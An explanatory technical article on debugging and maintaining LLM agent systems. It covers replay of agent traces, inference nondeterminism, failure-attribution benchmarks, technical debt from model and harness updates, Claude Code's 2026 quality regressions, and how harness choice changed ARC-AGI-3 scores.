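| 3 | Model | Writes `{"order": 1042, "line": 2, "reason": "broken"}` |
| 4 | Code | Checks the fields against the schema, and they pass |
| 5 | Model | Approves a refund for line 2 |
| 6 | Code | Looks up the price, €89.00, which is under the €100 limit |
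| 7 | Code | Issues the refund |
| 8 | Model | Writes an email asking the customer to return the lamp |
| 9 | Code | Sends the email |
| 10 | Code | Records that a floor lamp should arrive |
| 11 | Code | Scans the returned parcel, which contains a desk lamp |
| 12 | Code | Compares the two records and raises an error |

The stack trace points to the comparison at step 12, but the comparison is correct. The mistake is the line number at step 3, which passed the schema check because 2 is a valid line number. Without the comparison, the shop would have overpaid by €39.20 and seen no error.

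A developer who suspects step 3 can test it with a counterfactual replay:

1. Restore the records to their state just before step 3, in a test copy where no real money moves.
2. Replace the model's `"line": 2` with `"line": 1`.
3. Let the system continue from step 4, with the same desk lamp in the parcel.
4. Repeat this several times, then run the same number of replays with the original field.

The replays with the original field are a control, because the model acts again at step 5 and might recover from the mistake without the correction. If all five corrected replays succeed and one of the five uncorrected replays does too, the correction raised the success rate by 80 percentage points, not 100. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) calls the uncorrected replay a placebo.

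This test shows that correcting step 3 saves the run, but another correction might save it too. The refund would also have been right if the model had named line 1 at step 5. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) blames the later step if its job included catching the earlier mistake. Under that rule, step 5 is at fault if the designer meant it to check the line number, but not if it was only meant to apply the refund policy. Step 7 is the most visible step to blame because it paid out the money, but blaming it is the least useful. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) warns that the decision to take a harmful action is usually made at a different step from the one that carries it out.

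### What a trace needs to record

To replay step 3, the developer needs the exact text the model received, after the harness selected and shortened it. The trace should also record the versions of the model and the harness, the sampling settings, the arguments and result of every tool call, and each change to stored data. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for naming such fields so that different tools can read the same trace.

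Chen and colleagues measured how much seeing the inputs to each step helps in finding the faulty one. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three agent systems, with full traces. A language model that could search the whole trace identified the faulty step in 30 per cent of the runs. This fell to 19 per cent when the inputs were removed, and to 17 per cent when the system's configuration and design documents were removed as well.

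A developer can also use a log to rebuild an earlier state. In event sourcing, a program adds every change to a log and works out its current state by applying the entries in order. To return to the moment before step 3, it applies only the entries for steps 1 and 2. The saved event log in OpenHands, which Barbaste and colleagues describe, works this way. With a saved log, a developer can also resume an interrupted run, or fork a run by starting a second one from an earlier point.

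The developer can restore from the log only what the program wrote to it. If a command deleted a file or a payment service changed a balance, the developer has to restore the file or balance separately. A replay can easily miss something, as Liu and Lu (2026) show in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*. They took 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps, and reran the recorded code without calling a model. Only 42 runs reproduced the printed output, the database changes and the test result. When they reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 runs did.

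Most of those mismatches were harmless. Of the 29 runs that failed to match at first, 24 differed only in text about when login tokens expire, and they still ended with the right database changes and test result. But two replays of one run differed even though they agreed on every check, including the full contents of the database. When Liu and Lu then sent the same password-reset request in both, the responses were identical, but the databases no longer matched because the replays' random-number generators had reached different positions. This is one case in an old version of one benchmark, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

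### Why identical requests give different outputs

Model calls are harder to reproduce than runs of hand-written code. The same request often gets different replies even when developers set the model's temperature to zero, which makes the software always choose the most likely token.

A model can give different replies to the same prompt even when random sampling is turned off. The main cause is that the number of other requests on the server keeps changing, according to a 2025 analysis by the company Thinking Machines, quoted by Willison (2025). A common explanation is that many processors work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, but the calculations behind a typical reply rarely depend on which processor finishes first.

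Servers process requests from many users together in batches. Berkowitz, in *Defeating Nondeterminism In LLM Inference*, explains that the size of the batch can change the arithmetic for each request in it, because the software may split up long sums differently. As in network verification, rounding makes the result depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4:

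- (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 1,004 rounds down to 1,000.
- 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010, because 1,008 rounds up.

Real computers keep more digits, so the differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. If rounding puts "deny" just ahead of "approve", the model writes a different word, and everything after it can change too.

The fix is to use batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. They are slower because they cannot always split the work in the fastest way. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), published by Morph, which sells a code-editing service, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. With batch-invariant kernels, all the outputs matched. The paper puts the overhead at about 34 per cent, though this probably varies with the model and the hardware.

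A team that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can choose to accept that drawback. A customer of a commercial model service usually cannot control how its requests are batched, so a replay should reuse the recorded replies up to the step under test and then run the rest several times.

### Can a model find the faulty step?

Reading long traces is slow, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which people labelled the agent responsible and the decisive step. According to Naagarajan and Streif, the models in the original tests identified the decisive step in 25.5 per cent of runs in one part of the benchmark and 8.8 per cent in the other.

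Newer models do better. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, tested eleven models on 126 of those runs.

| Test | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 126 runs, random guess | – | 11.9% |
| Who&When, 126 runs, GPT-5.5 | – | 45.2% |
| TraceElephant, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full trace and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

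In separate repeated runs, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 named the right step 45.2 to 50.0 per cent of the time. Zhao and colleagues showed the models at most 1,500 characters of each step, which may have hidden some of the evidence. Naming the component is easier than naming the step, partly because there are fewer components to choose from. The table's TraceElephant results are from runs in which the model was also given the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, step accuracy on full traces fell to 26.1 per cent.

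A small model can also learn to identify which part caused a failure. *AgenTracer* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on failures labelled by replaying runs and by deliberately inserting errors. The model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18.18 per cent on the Who&When benchmark.

Some of the low scores reflect disagreement about the right answer. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had people label 486 failures and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.91 on customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, but 0.67 on software repairs, which averaged 120. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that many failures have several plausible causes, and that the belief that models are bad at finding the cause comes largely from benchmarks that accept only one answer. The lamp refund supports the first claim, since it has two defensible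 answers.

Inserting an error into a successful run avoids the disagreement, because the researchers know where they put it. *Who&When Pro* (2026) built 12,326 failures this way. But the insertion can leave clues to the error's location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one subset, the agent wrote no reasoning after the inserted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning located the error 99.7 per cent of the time.

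Labels on natural failures can have a similar flaw. In the runs that Naagarajan and Streif collected, always choosing the last step matched the label 67 to 96 per cent of the time. Most of these agents had given up while the task was still possible. No action had ruined the run, so by convention the label went to the point where the agent stopped. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the last-step rule did about as well as chance. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a rule that ignores the contents of the trace.

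ReplayRCA does not use labels. Canale and Soulis collected 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, from a simulated shop. A model reads the whole run, chooses one step and proposes a replacement action. The original agent then continues from there five times, and the score is its success rate minus that of the placebo. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 40 to 63. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.9. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant, so the ranking is little help in choosing between them.

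Agreement with other models was a poor guide to success. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model, on 87 per cent of the runs, but ranked eighth in repairs. In one refund case, most models rewrote the final email, and seven of those corrections succeeded in all five continuations. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the refund one step earlier, and none of its continuations succeeded, while the agent's original action succeeded in three out of five.

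These results are the best evidence that models can help with debugging, because a correction counted only if it worked. But they support only a modest role for models, since the failures came mostly from small models in an artificial shop, and for five of them no model produced a repair in any continuation. A developer could reasonably ask a model for a few possible causes and test each one by replay.

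### What a trace cannot show

A complete trace of the lamp refund shows that the model wrote `"line": 2`, but not why. The model may have misinterpreted "smaller", or it may tend to pick the last item in a list.

When a developer asks a model to explain its choice, the model generates more text, which can be plausible and still leave out what determined the choice. Reasoning that the model wrote before answering is better evidence because later tokens can depend on it, but it may also be incomplete. Developers often cannot read this reasoning, since some providers return only a summary or an encrypted block that the harness must send back with the next call. In ReplayRCA, Grok 4.7 used an average of 38,820 hidden reasoning tokens for each diagnosis, while its visible answer was under 200 tokens long.

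Opaque reasoning also complicates replay. A developer can correct a field in the trace but cannot edit an encrypted reasoning block, which may still contain the old conclusion. Deleting the block changes more than the field being tested.

Changing the input works better than asking the model about its error. The developer can swap the two lamps in the order and run step 3 another 20 times. If the model still writes line 2, which is now the right answer, it is probably choosing by position. If it switches to line 1, it is choosing the floor lamp wherever it appears, and the developer can try changing the word "smaller" next.

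Someone who has the model's weights can also examine its internal calculations. Naagarajan and Streif recorded the activations, the numbers a network calculates while it processes its input, and measured how far each run strayed from successful ones. When a failed run was compared with a successful one, the failed run had strayed further in 79 per cent of cases. A rule based on transcript length identified the failed run in 64 per cent. For failures in which no tool had reported an error, the activation method's figure was 62 per cent, where chance would give 50. The method can help people choose which runs to read first, but it does not show why a run failed, and customers of a closed model cannot use it.

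### Readable values between learned parts

Developers could debug the lamp refund because the model output a line number before approving the refund. If one model had turned the message directly into a payment of €89, there would have been no field to inspect, correct and replay. This is the main argument for putting readable values between learned parts. Code can also check these values, for instance by showing the customer a picture of the item and asking whether it is the right one.

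Readable values can reduce performance because they discard information. Suppose the first model gives line 2 a probability of 0.55 and line 1 a probability of 0.45, but passes on only "line 2". The next part then has no information about how close the probabilities were. Passing both probabilities fixes this example. Listing everything in a camera image that might matter to a driver is much harder, which is one reason to train a driving model from end to end.

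The drawbacks of readable values also depend on how the parts exchange information. In the harness experiment by Pan and colleagues, the version with separate agents scored slightly below the plain prompt and used more input tokens on the command-line tasks (4.2 million against 3.1 million). Pan and colleagues list losses during handoffs as an unsolved problem. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of readability. Readable values can even speed up learning. In DeepProbLog, a network that had to output digits learned faster than one that output sums.

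A readable value is useful for debugging only if later parts rely on it. At step 5, the model might ignore the line number and reread the customer's message. Replay can also reveal this. If changing the field from 2 to 1 doesn't change the refund, the decision is based on something else.

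## What happens when the model or the code is updated

Updating the model or the code around it can break a system that previously worked. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google explained why the effects of such changes are hard to contain. They borrowed the idea of technical debt, the extra maintenance work that builds up when developers take shortcuts to release software sooner, and argued that learned components add debts of their own, which are hard to see in the code. The paper draws on the engineers' experience and contains no measurements.

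One form of technical debt in these systems is entanglement, which means that engineers cannot change one input to a model without affecting how it uses the others. Suppose a shop trains a model to score refund requests for fraud, using the age of the customer's account and the number of earlier refunds. The shop then merges duplicate accounts, which raises the refund count of many honest customers. After retraining, the model relies less on that count and more on account age, so scores also change for customers whose records stayed the same. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

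Glue code moves data into and out of a general-purpose package. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" estimates that a mature system might be at most 5 per cent machine-learning code and at least 95 per cent glue code. Suppose a shop buys a fraud-detection package that accepts dates only as days since 1970, and 30 of the shop's programs each convert dates to that format. If the shop replaces the package, it has to change all 30 programs. If the programs all called one shared function to convert dates, the shop would have to change only that function.

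An undeclared consumer is a program that uses a model's output without the model's maintainers knowing. For example, the marketing team might read fraud scores from a log to decide who gets a discount voucher. If an updated model detects fraud better but gives most customers scores ten points higher, many honest customers lose their vouchers, and the fraud team has no reason to look for the problem. Restricting access to the log would have made the marketing team ask first.

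### Which warnings apply to language models

Entanglement also affects language models, even without retraining. When a shop edits its prompt, the model's weights stay the same, but any text in the context window can influence any part of the reply. A new line about tone can therefore affect a decision about money.

The warning about unstable inputs applies even more strongly to systems built on language models. Sculley and colleagues note that a system adapts to the errors of a model it depends on, so correcting those errors can make the system worse. Suppose a model approves too many refunds, and developers add "be strict" to its prompt. If the provider then releases a more careful model, the same instruction may make it refuse valid requests. Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, wrote that building on a language model is difficult partly because it "frequently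 changes underneath you".

Thresholds also need checking after every model update. The 96 per cent limit for skipping a refund review depends on the model's calibration, which can get worse even if the new model is more accurate overall.

Glue code has changed more. A language model accepts ordinary text, so it needs less conversion code than the fraud package, and connecting to another provider can be easy. But developers tune the harness's prompts and tools to particular models, which makes switching harder. Sculley and colleagues suggested that writing a clean solution may take less work than adapting a generic package. The developers of coding agents seem to agree, since Barbaste and colleagues found no general agent framework in any of the runtimes they studied.

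Undeclared consumers, which use a model's output without its maintainers' knowledge, are probably more common now because almost any program or person can use a text reply. A schema can guarantee that a field contains "angry" or "calm", but not that a new model will apply "angry" to the same customers. Sculley and colleagues also warned about models that influence their own future training data, for example by choosing which products people see, but this matters less to a team that never trains its model.

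### Thirty-five releases with the same model

Users tend to blame the model when a coding agent gets worse. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and varied the harness in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*. They tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding harness, with one copy of Qwen3-Next-80B on their own server. Each release attempted the same 50 SWE-bench Verified issues twice, with a ten-minute limit per attempt, for a total of 3,500 runs.

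The share of issues solved varied between 23 and 39 per cent and averaged 30.5 per cent, with no significant trend across releases (rank correlation 0.208, p = 0.231). Token use rose significantly (correlation 0.743, p < 0.0001), from about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. This is an increase of 71 per cent, though the paper calls it nearly double.

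Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the rise to an opening prompt about 8 per cent longer and to 18 per cent more model calls. The harness resends the whole conversation with every call, so tokens grow faster than the number of calls, but the two changes would still add at most about 39 per cent to the tokens used in a typical run (1.18² = 1.39). Longer tool results or a few very long runs may account for the rest. Failed attempts used 2.7 times as many tokens as successful ones.

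The harness may still have improved despite these success figures. With only 35 releases, a correlation of 0.208 is compatible with anything from a slight decline to a moderate improvement (a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.14 to 0.51). Two runs of the same release on the same issue disagreed 12.3 per cent of the time, which implies that chance alone typically moves a release's score by about 2.5 percentage points and the difference between two releases by about 3.5. Chance alone can't explain the full range of scores, but it could explain many of the smaller changes between neighbouring releases.

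Some updates clearly increased token use. Version 0.1.5 came out one day after version 0.1.4, with rewritten search tools and a new format for tool output. The agent still solved 26 per cent of issues, but it used 329,900 tokens per task instead of 216,600, an increase of 52 per cent. In version 0.3.0, token use more than doubled, from 259,000 to 599,600, while the success rate rose from 26 to 33 per cent. Both updates passed every automated check. The project had more than 300 tests of whether the software worked correctly, but none measured how many benchmark tasks the agent solved or how many tokens it used.

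The paper's figures for individual releases need some caution. Its discussion gives the two token increases as 139 and 182 per cent, and the paper reports two success rates for version 0.5.0 (27 and 32.5 per cent).

Ben Sghaier and colleagues also sorted the code changes into ten components and identified two as risky. One formats requests to the model and parses its replies, and the other manages the context window. This is plausible because both affect what the model reads, but the statistical evidence is weak. With nine factors, ten components, three measures of quality and two kinds of analysis, there were up to 540 tests, and about 27 of those would reach p < 0.05 by chance. The paper lists 11 that did. Ben Sghaier and colleagues say they corrected for the number of tests, but the p-values in their tables match the uncorrected ones.

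The study covers one harness, one model and a small sample of Python repairs from a benchmark with known defects. Some of the new code supported features that could not improve results on these repairs, such as a multilingual interface. Later releases may also have worked better with newer Qwen models, and the ten-minute limit may have disadvantaged releases that made more calls. The study is good evidence that a harness update can greatly raise costs without failing a test, but much weaker evidence that developing a harness brings no benefit.

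### Three changes to Claude Code

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced weeks of complaints about its coding agent to three changes in the product around the model. The changes did not affect customers who called the model directly through Anthropic's API.

Anthropic made the first change on March 4, when it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which influences how long the model reasons, from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most users left it at medium, and the company reversed the change on April 7.

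The second change involved prompt caching, in which the provider stores its processed version of a conversation so that the next call doesn't have to process it again. The provider deletes this stored version after a period of inactivity, so a user who returns after an hour has to wait while the model processes the whole conversation. On March 26, Anthropic tried to shorten this wait by removing old reasoning from the conversation once, when the user returned. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept removing reasoning on every later turn.

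The model still had a record of what it had done but gradually lost the record of why, so it became forgetful and repeated itself. The deletions also made the provider reprocess text it could otherwise have reused. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. It fixed the bug on April 10.

The third change was a line in the system prompt that told the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in final answers unless a task needed more. Anthropic added it on April 16 with the release of Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. During the investigation, engineers ran a wider set of evaluations than before and removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20. The post doesn't name the evaluation or specify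 whether the drop was in percentage points.

Internal tests had detected the loss of quality from lower effort, but Anthropic judged it acceptable. The caching bug got through reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and an unrelated display change hid it in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week. The prompt line passed several weeks of testing because the original evaluations showed no loss of quality.

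The changes were harder to diagnose because they overlapped. Each affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked inconsistent, and at first Anthropic could not easily tell them from normal variation in feedback.

### An outside audit of session logs

Users had also gathered their own evidence. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) audits 6,852 Claude Code session files from January 30 to April 1. Claude wrote the audit from the logs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits the audit to Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at AMD who posted it on GitHub.

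According to the audit, Claude Code read 6.6 files per edit between January 30 and February 12, but only 2.0 between March 8 and March 23. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2 to 33.7 per cent. From March, the logs no longer showed the model's reasoning, so the audit estimated its length from the length of a signature attached to each block. The two lengths had a correlation of 0.971 where both the reasoning and the signature were visible. By this estimate, the typical amount of reasoning was already down 67 per cent in late February.

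InfoQ says that the symptoms align closely with the three changes Anthropic identified as causes, but reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, before the first of those changes. Cherny disputed part of the audit in *Issue*, a Hacker News thread about it. He said that hiding the reasoning affected only the display, and that the reasoning itself could have been reduced by a different change on February 9, when Claude Code began letting Opus 4.6 decide how long to reason.

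In another comment, bcherny described five transcripts from a user who had kept effort on high. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, and had reasoned at length on the turns it got right. This makes the February change a plausible further cause, although Anthropic's post doesn't list it.

The audited logs show a real change in behaviour on the user's projects, but not how much of it Anthropic caused, because too much else changed. The user went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to ten or more in March, across ten projects. Opus 4.6 also came out during this time, so the comparison may mix two models. The audit's percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the good period and about 15,000 in the bad one.

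### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

Changing the harness can also change a benchmark score, even if the model stays the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary.

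| Astra's reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The well-known scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent come from different effort settings. The adapter raised the score by 35.9 points at maximum effort and by 45.1 at high effort. ARC Prize uses single runs, so small differences such as that between 98.6 and 99.9 per cent mean little.

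OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the likely reason an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again before every move. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, so Sol lost its early discoveries.

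OpenAI changed two settings so that the harness kept Sol's reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so discarding it also made the harness unlike Sol's training conditions. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its explanation is consistent with what the harness did.

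However, retained reasoning cannot fully explain Astra's improvement. With effort set to none, there should be little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised the score from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent. Better handling of the conversation's history probably explains much of that gain, but ARC Prize did not test the adapter's features separately.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that only Sol's score came from the standard harness, and that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same mistaken comparison. On the standard harness Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

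Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar comparison to promote Strands' own software. The post compares the score Strands got using Claude Opus 5 with that model's official score of 30.16 per cent. It doesn't name the task set, but it mentions 25 games, the same number as in the public demo set. The official score comes from ARC Prize's semi-private games, which are not public. Strands published its code, but ARC Prize doesn't verify outside claims by default.

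ARC Prize says the public games are harder, so the choice of games may not explain the high score. But Sol scored higher on the public games than on the official test, and developers can tune a harness to games they have seen. The Strands agent could also write and run programs, and it wrote 734 scripts. Its tools came from PRO-LONG, a research harness already tested on ARC-AGI-3, which weakens the claim that the agent used an ordinary production harness.

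| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Astra, 62.7% | The model with the same simple interface as its competitors |
| Astra, 99.9% | The model with its provider's way of managing context |
| Sol, 38.3% | The same kind of combination for an older model, on public games |
| Opus 5, 99.95% | The model with a shell, file tools and a research harness, apparently on public games |

ARC Prize prefers a simple harness because it wants to measure the model's general ability, not the skill of the people who built the software around it. The Decoder describes a test that supports this concern, in which Opus 4.6 with a hand-designed harness scored 97.1 per cent on a game the harness's designers knew and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. Preserving reasoning differs from using such a harness because it gives the model no strategy for any particular game.

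### Testing and releasing updates

These cases support pinning both the model and the harness, which means choosing exact versions and upgrading only after testing the new ones. Pinning the model alone would not have protected Claude Code's users. Pinning the harness takes deliberate work because most command-line coding agents update themselves or prompt users to upgrade, as Ben Sghaier and colleagues note. Programs should also set options such as reasoning effort explicitly, so that they don't inherit a new default. Sculley and colleagues recommend frozen copies of unstable inputs to avoid unexpected changes, but warn that the copies become outdated. An old harness may also lack security fixes.

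A prompt change needs testing as much as a code change does, and the test has to be large enough. Suppose repeated runs disagree as often as they did in the Qwen Code study. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop of 3 percentage points on a fixed set of tasks, a developer would need this many runs of each version:

runs = 2.8² × 0.123 / 0.03² ≈ 1,070

Here 0.123 is the share of repeated runs that disagree, and 2.8 is the standard multiplier for an 80 per cent chance of detection at the 5 per cent significance level. The Qwen Code study used 100 runs per release, so it would usually miss such a drop. Doing 1,070 runs for every edit may be too expensive, but a developer could run a small set after each edit and the full set before a release. Large jumps in token use are easier to detect, and an automatic limit could have stopped the 52 per cent increase in version 0.1.5.

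Releasing an update gradually can catch problems that a fixed set of test tasks misses. The company gives the new version to a small random group of users and compares their results with everyone else's over the same days. This separates the effect of the update from changes in how people work, which is not possible with one user's logs. The trial has to last long enough for rare conditions to occur, such as a user returning to an idle session. Releasing one change at a time also makes a fault easier to trace.

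Anthropic has promised gradual releases and longer trial periods for changes that might reduce quality, and a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also plans to have more employees use the same version as customers. These measures address the failures it described, but the post contains no evidence yet of how well they work.

Anyone who publishes a score should name the harness and its version, the reasoning effort, the tools, the task set and the number of runs. ARC Prize now reports the scores from its two harnesses separately. Developers need the standard score to compare models under the same conditions, but the adapter score is more informative if they plan to use OpenAI's context management.
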